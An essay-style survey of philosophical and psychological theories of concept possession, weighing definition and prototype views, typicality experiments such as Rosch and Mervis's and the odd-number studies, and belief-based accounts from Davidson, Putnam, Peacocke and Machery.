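# Is having a concept the same as knowing the statistically reliable features of its instances?

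## What it is to have a concept, and the statistical answer

A concept is a part of a thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use the same concept of birds to think that birds lay eggs or that the cat has caught a bird. By convention, the name of a concept goes in capitals, so BIRD is the concept of birds. To have (or "possess") a concept is to be able to think thoughts that contain it.

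Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it takes to have a concept. One answer is that having the concept BIRD consists in knowing the features birds reliably have, such as flying, having feathers and laying eggs. Hardly anyone doubts that people who have the concept usually know such things. The dispute is over whether this knowledge constitutes having the concept or is something people learn about birds once they can already think about them.

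### What concepts are for

*Concepts*, an encyclopedia survey (Prinz 2005), lists five roles that theorists commonly give to concepts. Suppose a person sees something small land on a fence. The concept BIRD is part of her thought about it. She classifies it as a bird rather than a bat or a leaf. She infers that it will probably fly off if she comes closer. She can tell someone else about it with the word "bird", which she understands through the concept. And her concept refers to birds, so if the thing on the fence turns out to be a leaf, she was wrong.

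We can ask three questions about a concept such as BIRD. The first is what sort of thing it is. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the main options as a representation in the mind, an ability (say, to tell birds from other things and draw inferences about them), or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. The second question, which philosophers call the question of individuation, is what makes the concept BIRD and not BAT. The third, the question of possession, is what a person needs in order to have the concept.

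An answer to one of these questions limits the possible answers to the others. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* notes that if concepts are abstract objects outside space and time, it is hard to see how anyone comes to have one. In his own *Concepts*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1998) points out that if concepts were pumpkins, having a concept would be having a pumpkin. Philosophers traditionally first said what a concept is, then derived what it takes to have one. Fodor says most theorists of his own day went the other way. They began with what a person who has the concept BIRD can do, and took the concept to be whatever such a person has.

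Anyone who has the concept BIRD knows a great deal about birds, from the fact that they have feathers to the name of a neighbour's parrot. Many philosophers hold that only some of this knowledge belongs to the concept, and that the rest belongs to what Prinz calls the person's conception of birds, which varies from one person to the next. Theories of concepts differ mainly in where they draw the line. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" for the representation that figures in thought and "conception" for all the stored information, whereas many psychologists have used "concept" for the stored information. On the psychologists' usage, it is nearly trivial that a concept is a body of knowledge, and the only open question is which knowledge it includes. Whether having BIRD is the same as knowing the statistically reliable features of birds is worth arguing over when "concept"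 means the representation that figures in thought.

### The definition theory

The oldest answer is that a concept is a definition. The stock example is BACHELOR, whose parts, on this theory, are UNMARRIED and MAN. In *The Classical View*, Smith and Medin (1981) explain that each feature must be necessary, so every instance of the concept has it, and that the features must be jointly sufficient, so anything with all of them is an instance. A square, for example, is a closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles. If the definition left out equal angles, a rhombus would also qualify. Smith and Medin suggest "animate" and "feathered" as illustrative features of BIRD. The definition of ROBIN includes both, along with whatever distinguishes robins from other birds.

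The "must" is meant strictly. Smith and Medin imagine that no bachelor wears a wedding band. Not wearing one would then be as common among bachelors as being unmarried, but it still would not be part of the definition, because a bachelor who put on a ring would still be a bachelor. He would stop being one if he married.

Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, explain why the theory went without a serious challenge from antiquity until the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology. It explained several things with one short list of parts. On this theory, we learn BACHELOR by putting UNMARRIED and MAN together, and we sort someone under it by checking whether both apply. The concept refers to whoever satisfies both. We can infer "Smith is a man" from "Smith is a bachelor" without surveying bachelors, because the premise already contains MAN. Philosophers call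 truths of this kind, which hold by meaning alone, analytic.

Another attraction of definitions, according to Fodor, is that the conditions that make a concept what it is are also the ones a person has to grasp in order to have it. The parts of a definition settle which concept it is, so BACHELOR is the concept made of UNMARRIED and MAN. Since nobody can have a whole without having its parts, whoever has BACHELOR also has UNMARRIED and MAN. Fodor is critical of definitions, but he calls this synthesis "no small achievement" and thinks that in some respects nobody has improved on it. It is incomplete, however, because definitions end in concepts that have no definition, and those need some other account.

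The definitions proved hard to find. Philosophers had long taken KNOWLEDGE to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Laurence and Margolis retell a later one. Henry turns on the television to watch the Wimbledon final and sees McEnroe beat Connors. The cameras have failed and the screen is showing last year's match, but McEnroe is meanwhile beating Connors again. Henry's belief that McEnroe is this year's champion is true and justified, but few people would say he knows it.

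Everyday concepts are no easier to define. Laurence and Margolis discuss Fodor's example of the verb "paint". If painting a thing were just covering it with paint, an exploding paint factory would paint the spectators. If an agent must do the covering, someone who kicks a bucket of paint over her new shoes has painted them. If the agent must also do it intentionally, Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but he actually painted a picture on the ceiling. Even the stock example, "bachelor", is open to question. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, an earlier survey with the same title, ask whether the Pope is a bachelor.

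Psychologists looked for definitions in the laboratory and did not find them either. If the concept CONVINCE is made of CAUSE and BELIEVE, using it should take more mental work than using BELIEVE alone, but Margolis and Laurence report that no experiment has shown such a difference. People also treat robins as better examples of birds than chickens, which a definition of BIRD does not explain.

Doubts about analytic truth, chiefly those of the philosopher W. V. Quine, completed the case against the theory that concepts are definitions. A definition theorist has to say which inferences define a concept and which merely hold of its instances, and cannot do so by appealing to necessity. Two is necessarily a prime number, but, as Fodor observes, people presumably had the concept TWO for millennia before anyone had the concept of a prime.

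None of this refutes the theory. Smith and Medin point out that the lack of definitions shows only how much progress has been made, and that one good definition of GAME would disprove the claim that it has none. Some philosophers think that people hold definitions tacitly and cannot easily bring them to mind. Still, two thousand years of searching have produced few examples, which most researchers have taken as evidence against the theory, and it is fairly good evidence.

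### Reliability in place of necessity

According to Fodor's fifth chapter, much of cognitive science replaced the definition theory of concepts with a statistical one. Both theories associate a concept with a set of features. On the definition theory, a feature belongs to BIRD if nothing could be a bird without it, while on the statistical theory, it belongs if a bird is very likely to have it. Flying meets only the statistical test, because most birds fly but ostriches do not.

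The definition theory requires that nothing could be an instance of the concept (C) without having the feature (F). The statistical account requires only that P(F | C), the probability that a C has F, be high, and Fodor's statement of it sets no threshold for "high". If no bachelor wore a wedding band, going without one would pass the statistical test perfectly, even though it fails the definition theory's test.

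Fodor formulates the thesis as the claim that concepts are bundles of statistically reliable features, so that to have a concept is to know "which properties the things it applies to reliably exhibit". On this view, to have BIRD is to know that birds fly, have feathers and lay eggs. "Birds fly" is here a generic, a generalisation without "all" or "most" in front of it, and penguins do not make it false. Fodor adds that the person may also need to know some of the concept's hierarchy, such as that BIRD comes below ANIMAL and above ROBIN.

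The statistical theory, like the definition theory, leaves vague what counts as a feature. No property is more reliable among birds than being a bird. If the bundle for BIRD contained only that property, the thesis would be true but empty. Fodor raises the same worry about VEHICLE and calls the lack of an answer scandalous, but he moves on because his own objections do not depend on it.

The thesis joins two claims. The first is that what makes a concept BIRD is a set of properties that birds reliably have, whether or not they have them necessarily. The second is that having BIRD consists, at least in part, in believing certain things about birds. Fodor calls accounts that include the second claim "cognitivist", though "belief-based" is plainer. He notes that definition theorists already held this claim and that statistical theorists kept it unchanged.

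One can hold either claim without the other. A definition theorist rejects the statistical claim but keeps the belief-based one, since on that theory a person who has the concept BACHELOR believes that bachelors are unmarried. The reverse combination is less familiar. A theorist who regards concepts as abilities could say that a concept is BIRD because of its tie to feathers, flight and eggs, but that having it takes only a capacity to respond to those features and sort by them, with no belief that birds have them. An objection to prototypes may therefore not apply to belief-based accounts, and an objection to belief-based accounts applies to definitions as much as to statistics.

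The belief-based claim is more or less demanding depending on what having the beliefs involves. Laurence and Margolis distinguish two models of how a concept relates to its features. On the containment model, FEATHERED is part of BIRD, so nobody can think BIRD without thinking FEATHERED. On the inferential model, a person can think BIRD alone and need only be disposed to infer from something being a bird that it has feathers. The inferential model requires less of someone who has a passing thought about a bird. It also handles exceptions better, since someone disposed to make the inference can still refrain from making it about a plucked chicken.

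Fodor opposes the statistical view that he describes. "I come to bury prototypes, not to exposit them," he writes. A prototype is a mental summary of the features typical of a category's members. His own position is atomism, the claim that having one concept never requires having any other particular concept or belief. Since he is arguing against the statistical view, there is reason to check whether anyone holds it. He credits it to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, but she claimed much less.

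Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), starts from the fact that attributes come in clusters. Wings go with feathers more often than with fur, and categories that follow such clusters give the most information for the least effort. But she warns that prototypes "do not constitute a theory of representation of categories", and she offers her principles as an account of the categories found in a culture, not as a model of how an individual speaker's mind handles them. A thesis about what it is for one person to have the concept BIRD goes well beyond this, but it is a recognized position. Margolis and Laurence, in their survey of the field, describe a prototype theory on which the structure of most single-word concepts consists of conditions that instances tend to meet, which is another way of putting the statistical claim about features.

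### Four demands on an account of concepts

Fodor sets five conditions on any theory of concepts. Two of them, that concepts are particular items in the mind and that people learn many of them, are less useful for distinguishing the rival accounts of BIRD. The other three become four demands when one is split in two.

An account of concepts should explain how people sort things. Much of mental life consists in applying concepts, and most experiments on concepts measure how people apply them, such as what they call a bird, how quickly they decide, and how many mistakes they make. The statistical view starts with an advantage in explaining this, because people do seem to identify birds by features like feathers and flight.

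An account of what it is to have a concept should allow different people to have the same one. Fodor wants it to turn out that he and Aristotle both have FOOD, and that he and a four-year-old both have HOUSE, despite the differences in what they know. If no two people shared WATER, the generalisation that thirsty people seek water would be true of at most one person, and psychology would have very little to generalise about. Two people can share a concept without anything passing between them. Laurence and Margolis argue that each can have an instance of the same concept, just as two people can utter the same sentence by each producing an instance of it.

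Concepts also have to combine. Anyone who can think that the cat is chasing the bird can think that the bird is chasing the cat, and the obvious explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Likewise, the content of BROWN BIRD should come from BROWN and BIRD and how they are combined, which philosophers call compositionality. Whatever makes BIRD the concept it is must then be something BIRD keeps in every combination, and Fodor rests most of his case against the statistical view on this requirement.

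Finally, an account has to fix what the concept is about, or at least be compatible with some account that does. BIRD applies to all birds and nothing else, regardless of what a given person calls a bird. A concept that did not apply to birds would not be BIRD, but two concepts can apply to the same things and still be different. TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL apply to exactly the same figures, and Laurence and Margolis count them as two concepts.

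Fodor calls his conditions fallible but not negotiable. He derives them from the assumption that thinking is the processing of mental representations. Those who regard concepts as abilities tend to reject that assumption, but they can hardly ignore the conditions, since sorting, combining and referring are all on Prinz's list of what concepts are commonly taken to be for.

If concepts were definitions, the same information would explain both how people sort things and what their concepts refer to. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers at first hoped or assumed that a single body of information would explain both, but they have since had to treat them as separate questions. Prinz mentions duck decoys. A person who glances across a pond at a painted wooden duck will sort it under BIRD because it has the right shape and sits on the water as ducks do, even though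 BIRD does not apply to it.

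## The case for statistical knowledge: prototype theory

The statistical view gets most of its support from experiments on how people sort things. Psychologists developed it into prototype theory in the 1970s. Laurence and Margolis explain that, on this theory, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties typical of the concept's instances, with some properties counting for more than others. A robin has nearly all the properties typical of birds, while an ostrich neither flies nor sings but has enough of the others to fall under the concept BIRD.

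### Family resemblance

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call by one word, such as "game", need not have anything in common. One game may share something with a second, and the second with a third, while the first and third share nothing. He called this a family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, were the first to test whether everyday categories work this way, and whether the members that most resemble the others are those people find most typical.

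Rosch and Mervis took six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and chose 20 members of each. Rosch already had ratings of how well each member fitted people's idea of the category, with chairs first among furniture and telephones last. Four hundred psychology students then listed the attributes of six items each, one from every category, with a minute and a half per item. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false, and credited items with attributes that the students had listed only for other members.

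Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. A chair scores highly if it shares many attributes with other furniture. The scores ranked the items in nearly the same order as the typicality ratings did. The rank correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical orders.

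Four of the categories had only one attribute that belonged to all 20 members, and two had none. For fruit it was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. The most typical members, however, had a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared 2. For clothing the figures were 21 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suspected that this is why definitions seem plausible. If the word "vehicle" makes people think of cars and buses, they will naturally suppose that all vehicles are alike. Even after taking part, their students insisted that the members of a category have many attributes in common, although they could not name one without a counterexample.

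These are correlations, and the students had learned the categories years before. To find out whether resemblance produces typicality, Rosch and Mervis made up categories of their own. Thirty students learned to sort strings of letters into two groups. One group of six began JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, with each string dropping a letter from one end and adding a new one at the other. No letter occurred in all six strings, and the middle strings had the most in common with the rest. (The students saw the letters of each string in scrambled order, so they could not simply spot the pattern.)

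In categories built like this, students made an average of 2.8 errors learning the middle strings and 5.5 learning the end ones. After practice, they classified the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the end ones in 692, and they ranked the middle ones as better examples. None of these differences appeared in control categories, where every string overlapped equally with the others. Rosch and Mervis then taught the control strings to new students alongside a rival category that used some of the same letters. The strings that shared the fewest letters with the rival category were the easiest to learn, with 7.1 errors compared with 12.6 for those that shared the most.

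Categories of letter strings learned in under an hour are very different from a concept like BIRD. But the experimenters controlled the structure of the categories, so the results are good evidence that items are typical because they share features with members of their own category and not with members of others.

### What typicality predicts

Typicality predicts not only how people rate examples but also how they perform on other tasks, and psychologists call these regularities typicality effects. According to Laurence and Margolis, people confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes about typical examples. Typical examples are easier to learn, as they were with the letter strings. They also tend to come to mind first when people hear the name of a category.

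Laurence and Margolis describe a simple mechanism that would produce several of these effects. To decide whether something is a fruit, the mind compares its features with those in the fruit prototype, adding to a running total for each match and subtracting for each mismatch. If the total reaches a threshold, the thing is judged to be a fruit. An apple matches on most features, so its total reaches the threshold quickly. A pomegranate needs more comparisons, which take longer and leave more room for error.

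How often we meet things doesn't seem to explain how typical they are. *5.2 Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, points out that people see rugs as often as tables, but tables are much more typical furniture. Association is a better rival explanation. People may be quick to agree that a robin is a bird because "robin" makes them think of "bird", without comparing any features.

In *Concepts as Prototypes*, the psychologist James Hampton reports an experiment that separates typicality from association. He compared typical birds (nightingale, swift, dove) with atypical ones (ostrich, penguin, emu) that people name equally often when they list birds. He also compared birds that people name often (eagle, hawk, duck) with equally typical ones that they seldom name (cuckoo, peacock, turkey). Making the task harder, by mixing in questions such as whether a bat is a bird rather than whether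 a bus is, increased the effect of typicality on response times but didn't change the effect of naming frequency. In the easier version, the effect of naming frequency shrank when people had already classified some of the items as animals, while the effect of typicality stayed the same. Typicality therefore can't be just how strongly people associate an item with its category. It matters more when people have to look closely at features to tell birds from things that resemble them, as we would expect if they were comparing each item with a prototype.

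Hampton also cites a study by Kiran and Thompson of four patients who had lost the ability to name many things. Some practised on typical members of a category and others on atypical ones. Practice on atypical members carried over to the rest of the category, while practice on typical members did not. If a category is a region with the prototype at its centre, atypical members are scattered around its edges, so practising on them would cover more of the region. Four patients is a very small sample, but no one would have expected this result from association.

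### Weighing the features

A prototype theorist has to say how much each feature counts. Many use a measure of similarity devised by the psychologist Amos Tversky. If I and J are the sets of features of two things, then

Sim(I, J) = a·f(I ∩ J) − b·f(I − J) − c·f(J − I)

The first term adds points for features that the two things being compared share. The other two subtract points for features that only one of them has, and a, b, c and f set the weights. Laurence and Margolis apply the formula to a BIRD prototype with six equally weighted features (flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees, eats insects). A robin has all six and scores 6. A chicken only lays eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4. Equal weights don't work, because a typical bat, which flies, is small and eats insects, scores 3 − 3 = 0 and comes out more like a bird than a chicken does.

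The category validity of a feature is P(feature | category), the probability that a member of the category has the feature. Its cue validity is P(category | feature), the probability that something with the feature belongs to the category. Nearly all birds lay eggs, so laying eggs has high category validity for BIRD, but its cue validity is low because fish and insects lay eggs too.

In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 animals are birds, and we weight each feature by the product of its two validities.

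| Feature | Birds with it | Others with it | Category validity | Cue validity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 180 | 220 | 0.90 | 180/400 = 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Has feathers | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 200/200 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lays eggs | 200 | 600 | 1.00 | 200/800 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sings | 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 100/120 = 0.83 | 0.417 |

An animal's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and we classify it as a bird if the score is at least 1. To keep things simple, we subtract nothing for missing features. The last column of the next table gives the scores we would get from category validity alone.

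| Animal | Features | Score with products | Score with category validity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | all four | 2.07 | 3.4 |
| Penguin | feathers, eggs | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Cicada | flies, eggs, sings | 1.07 | 2.4 |
| Butterfly | flies, eggs | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Bat | flies | 0.41 | 0.9 |

With the products as weights, the robin scores well above the threshold and the penguin scores closer to it, which fits the fact that people find penguins less typical. The butterfly and the bat fall below the threshold. The cicada wrongly passes too, but it scores lower than the penguin, so raising the threshold to 1.2 would exclude it. Adding a feature such as having a beak, and raising the threshold to match, would also exclude it.

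If features are weighted by category validity alone, laying eggs counts as much as having feathers, because every bird does both. The penguin then scores 2.0, barely above the butterfly's 1.9, and both pass a threshold of 1. The cicada scores higher than the penguin, so no threshold could include every bird and exclude every insect.

Cue validity alone has a different problem, because it can be high for a feature that few birds have. Suppose two of the 200 birds, and no other animals, wear numbered leg rings. Wearing a ring would then have a cue validity of 1, the same as having feathers, but the product would be only 0.01.

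Fodor's version of the statistical view requires only knowledge of category validity, which is how common a property is among members of a category. Someone who knew only this about birds would have no reason to treat feathers as a better sign of a bird than laying eggs. A better version of the view is that having the concept BIRD is knowing which properties are common among birds and uncommon elsewhere. This requires more, since a person must also know something about non-birds such as bats and butterflies.

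Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance scores were a kind of category validity, since they weighted an attribute by how many members had it. This worked because every item they scored was already in the category. Category validity also ranks the robin above the penguin, and it becomes a problem only when non-members, such as butterflies, have to be excluded. Rosch and Mervis measured overlap with other categories separately. For pictures of cars, the more attributes a car shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the less typical it tended to be (a correlation of −0.86).

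The two validities may also explain which concepts come first. Rosch and Mervis report that children learn "chair" before "furniture" or "kitchen chair", and that adults usually call a chair a "chair". They explain this by claiming that cue validity is highest at this middle level. But it can't be on the strict definition, because every chair is a piece of furniture, so something with legs is at least as likely to be furniture as to be a chair. The product of the two validities, however, can be higher for a middle-level concept than for a more general one. In the invented example, the four weights for BIRD add up to 2.07. For ANIMAL, every cue validity is 1, but few animals have feathers or sing, so the weights add up to only 1.52.

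### Summaries, best examples and remembered birds

The word "prototype" suggests a single example, and some psychologists do use it for the most typical member of a category. Hampton argues that a prototype is better understood as an abstract summary. Apples may be red, green, brown or yellow, and a summary can record the whole range, while a best apple would have to be one of these colours. The summary does not describe an ideal apple, since an apple that was all four colours at once would be very atypical.

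Hampton thinks that such summaries explain four facts about ordinary concepts. Concepts have borderline cases, and some of their members are more typical than others. People asked what a word means answer with generic statements, and they can seldom state a rule for what falls under the concept. All four facts would follow if we compare a thing with a summary and count it as an instance when the match is good enough.

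The last of these is easiest to see in the invented example, where the scores and the threshold of 1 are equivalent to the rule that a bird either has feathers, or else flies, sings and lays eggs. Hampton notes that comparing things with a prototype always amounts to following some such complicated logical rule. Someone could follow the rule perfectly without ever thinking to put it into words.

People readily use generics to describe a category. Asked to describe birds, they commonly begin with wings and flying rather than feathers, although feathers alone would distinguish birds from everything else. Hampton warns that BIRD is unusual in having such a feature. It is much harder to say what distinguishes fish or insects from other animals, so using birds as the example makes concepts seem easier to define than they usually are.

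The evidence on borderline cases comes largely from *Natural categories* (1978), in which 30 students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two separate sessions. They agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. They disagreed about bookends, and many changed their minds between sessions. Hampton later tested whether people at least know which cases are clear. He and a student let one group answer "definitely yes", "possibly" or "definitely no", and asked another group for a plain yes or no. A week later, the first group repeated 73% of their answers and the second 83%. More than 5% of the answers in the study changed from one "definitely" to the other.

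One would expect this from a threshold and some random variation, which Hampton admits he has to assume. It is also consistent with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that vague words have precise meanings that we know only in part, since partial knowledge would make people waver too. Hampton accepts that Williamson's account is compatible with prototypes in the mind, but the prototype would then be a person's imperfect grasp of the concept rather than the concept itself.

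Exemplar theory explains much of the same evidence without a summary. It holds that a person remembers particular birds she has met and classifies a new animal by its average similarity to them. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton 2024) describes a case that seems to favour summaries. Posner and Keele made two patterns of nine dots and taught people to sort distorted versions of them. Afterwards people could easily classify the two originals, which they had never seen. However, each original resembles all of its distortions, so memory of the distortions would be enough to explain this. Other experiments suggest that people do form summaries under some conditions. The difference matters for the statistical view because, if exemplar theory is right, a person might have BIRD without having stored any general belief that birds fly, although she could work it out from the birds she remembers.

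### Odd numbers

Some concepts have definitions that people know. For example, a number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated two of Rosch's experiments with four such concepts: ODD NUMBER, EVEN NUMBER, FEMALE and PLANE GEOMETRY FIGURE. They used SPORT, VEHICLE, FRUIT and VEGETABLE for comparison.

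People graded the members of all eight categories. For example, they rated 8 as a better even number than 34. They also confirmed typical members faster than atypical ones, in both the defined categories and the others. In a third experiment, Armstrong and her colleagues asked new volunteers whether being an odd number, a fruit and so on is a matter of degree. The volunteers said that being an odd number is not, but then graded the odd numbers anyway. Laurence and Margolis add that nobody thought being an even number was a matter of degree, and that many people thought being a fruit was not a matter of degree either.

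Psychologists had inferred from typicality effects that the concept FRUIT is a prototype. If ODD NUMBER, which has a definition, shows the same effects, then they do not prove that a concept is a prototype. FRUIT may still be one, and people may even have a prototype of even numbers, with small size and familiarity among its features. But that prototype could not constitute the concept EVEN NUMBER, because 34 is exactly as even as 8, as everyone in the experiment knew.

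Laurence and Margolis suggest that typicality judgements reflect how many of a category's usual signs something has. People can use those signs without thinking that having them makes something a member. One could therefore keep prototypes and drop the idea that a robin is more of a bird than an ostrich.

Hampton largely concedes the point about ratings. When people have to rank things, they use whatever gives them an order. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more like other names. Hampton puts more weight on how typicality affects performance, and cites evidence that its effects are different in defined categories than in others. Faster answers for typical items don't support his case on their own, since Armstrong and her colleagues found them for typical numbers too. His experiment with the bats and buses is better evidence, because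 the typicality effect grew when the wrong answers resembled the right ones.

### A core and a quick test

Several psychologists responded to results like these by proposing that a concept has both a core, which determines what it applies to, and an identification procedure, which people use for quick decisions. Armstrong and her colleagues sketched such an account themselves, although they went on to argue that lists of features are too sparse to describe concepts in general. For EVEN NUMBER, the core would be divisibility by two, and the identification procedure might be checking whether a number looks like familiar even numbers. In an example that Laurence and Margolis quote from Smith and colleagues, we usually tell someone's gender from clothes, hair and voice, while the core of the concept concerns sexual organs.

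Dividing the concept explains how people can grade even numbers while denying that evenness comes in degrees. But it gives up most of the statistical view. If the core makes the concept what it is, then someone who knew the core of BIRD but had no idea that birds typically fly would still have BIRD. Knowing the reliable features would be a useful skill that goes with the concept. And if the core is a definition, the view faces the old difficulty that nobody has found definitions for most concepts. The psychologist Barbara Malt observes that people often don't know necessary and sufficient features for natural kinds, such as animals and plants, even though concepts of these kinds seem closer to having a core than concepts of artefacts do.

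It is also unclear whether people use the core when they have one. If the division is right, anyone who knows the definition and has time to apply it should answer correctly. But *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classified 798 as odd, and many failed to accept scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, as triangles. They made these errors with and without time pressure, even when they could state the full definition. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798.

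Prototype theory explains these answers rather well, since 798 has two odd digits and looks less like the familiar even numbers than 400 does. But we need the definition to explain why the answers are wrong: 798 is divisible by two, so it is even no matter how many people sort it with the odd numbers.

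## The case for belief: concepts as what one takes to be true of things

The adults who called 798 odd were wrong about one number but right about so many others that it would be strange to conclude they lacked the concept ODD NUMBER. But suppose someone was wrong about everything to do with trees. She uses the word "tree", but she doesn't believe that trees grow, have roots or leaves, or are bigger than ants. When a friend asks her to point to a tree, she points to a puddle. It is hard to see what would make any of her thoughts a thought about trees, so she seems to have learned the word without having the concept TREE.

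Many philosophers and psychologists conclude that having the concept TREE consists at least partly in believing the right sort of things about trees. Fodor attacks this family of views in *Having Concepts* (2004), and thinks it dominated English-language philosophy of mind for a century. Its proponents disagree about which beliefs a person needs and whether those beliefs have to be true.

### How much of it must be true

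The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have a single belief about a tree without having many others. His essay *Rational Animals* discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm thinks anyone watching would be right to say the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

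The oak is the oldest tree nearby, so Davidson asks whether the dog, if it believes that the cat climbed the oak, also believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree nearby. These are different beliefs, since a person could have one without the other, but Davidson finds it hard even to make sense of the question when it is about a dog. One could say instead that the dog believes, of that particular object, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the object. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of it in some way. To think of it as a tree, he says, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, but unless the dog had a good number of them, we would have no reason to call its belief a belief about a tree.

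The same goes for hoping or fearing that the cat went up the oak. Davidson requires beliefs, and he thinks many of them must be true, because mistakes get their content from a background of true beliefs. Someone who thinks that pines drop all their needles every autumn can be wrong about pines because she has enough true beliefs to be thinking of pines in the first place. The woman who points to the puddle has no such background, so it is unclear whether she is even mistaken about trees.

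The argument is weakest where it moves from how we recognise a belief to what it takes to have one. We might need to know a great deal about a dog before we could tell that its belief was about a tree, but the dog might have the belief anyway. Davidson answers that a thought's identity depends on its logical relations to other thoughts. That is close to what he set out to show, so someone who doubts his conclusion is likely to doubt this too.

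Davidson also believed that only creatures with language have beliefs, a claim that *Davidson on Believers* disputes. His argument about trees doesn't depend on this claim. He admits that the need for background beliefs suggests only that there can't be much thought without language, and someone could accept the argument and still credit dogs with many beliefs about trees.

Another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, requires less. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he imagines a speaker who knows only that the word "tiger" applies to physical objects of some kind. This speaker can say "tigers have mass" or "give me a tiger". But if he points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there is little point in discussing tigers with him. Putnam concludes that a community has minimum standards for using words, much as it has for driving. Anyone who has acquired the word "tiger" must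 know its stereotype, the conventional idea of a tiger as a big yellow cat with black stripes. The standards depend on the community. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches, though another community could easily require its speakers to tell elms from beeches.

A stereotype in this sense can be false. If a mutation turned every tiger white, stripes would still be part of the stereotype, at least for a time. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) imagines that all lemons turn blue. The first person to report this would deny that lemons are yellow while still associating the word "lemon" with the idea of a yellow fruit. A speaker therefore needn't believe the stereotype, as long as she knows it goes with the word. If lemons stayed blue, the stereotype would eventually change, and Putnam thinks the meaning of "lemon" would change with it.

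Putnam thus requires speakers to know a convention, that people think of tigers as striped, which can be true even if tigers aren't striped. He adds that we could hardly communicate if most of our stereotypes weren't fairly accurate. He regards his claim as empirical and describes a test in which an adult with excellent English who has never learned "tiger" asks people what the word means. If Putnam is right, they will usually mention stripes. They surely would, but they might do so only because stripes are the most useful feature to mention to someone who wants to recognise a tiger.

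Putnam's argument is also about words rather than concepts. The man with the snowball falls short as a speaker of English, but on Putnam's account his word "tiger" still applies to tigers, because the community settles what it applies to. If he can use the word to ask for a tiger, one might think that he can also want one, and then he would have the concept TIGER while knowing almost nothing about tigers. Putnam's argument gives us a standard for competent speech, but we need a further argument to show that the same standard applies to thought.

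### Inferences and stored information

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke identifies a concept by what someone who has it is ready to infer or judge. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a review of Peacocke's book *A Study of Concepts*, explains how this works for conjunction, the concept that we express with "and". A person has this concept if she has exactly one concept C for which she finds inferences of the following forms "primitively compelling", and finds them so because they have these forms:

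- from the two premises p and q, infer p C q
- from p C q, infer p
- from p C q, infer q

A person finds an inference primitively compelling when she finds it compelling, has not worked it out from other premises or principles, and does not need to regard its correctness as depending on anything else.

So far we have a condition on the thinker, which leaves open what the concept contributes to the truth of her thoughts. For that, Peacocke adds what he calls a determination theory. The concept stands for whatever function guarantees that the three inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. If p and q are both true, the first inference requires p C q to be true. If p is false, p C q must be false as well, since otherwise the second inference would take us from a truth to a falsehood. The third inference does the same for q. That covers every case:

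| p | q | p C q | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | first inference |
| true | false | false | third inference |
| false | true | false | second inference |
| false | false | false | second or third inference |

This is the truth table for "and". The concept OR would fail the test, because "it is raining or snowing" does not imply "it is raining".

Peacocke therefore requires a disposition to make correct inferences rather than a correct belief. A child could have the concept of conjunction without believing anything about conjunction. Having the concept RED partly requires being ready to judge that something is red when one sees it in suitable circumstances. Ludwig points out that we can't expect such judgements always to be true, since an experience can be a good reason for a false belief. He suggests that they need only be rational.

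As Ludwig says, conjunction is one of the easiest cases, because the truth table gives the whole meaning of "and". BIRD is much harder, because there is no truth table to settle which inferences a person must be ready to make in order to have the concept. Perhaps she must be ready to infer that a bird is an animal, but it is unclear whether she must also be ready to infer that it has feathers or that it hatched from an egg. Fodor thinks that even the condition for having the concept of conjunction is circular, because nobody could meet it without already having the concept.

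In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), the philosopher of science Edouard Machery starts from psychology. He takes a concept of dogs to be a body of information about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most of her higher thinking, such as sorting things, reasoning, or understanding a sentence about dogs. The rest of what she knows about dogs is background knowledge, which she uses only when the default information isn't enough. Most people will agree that a cheetah can outrun a man, even though a day-old cheetah can't. Machery takes this as a sign that newborn cheetahs don't come to mind unless something prompts us to think of them.

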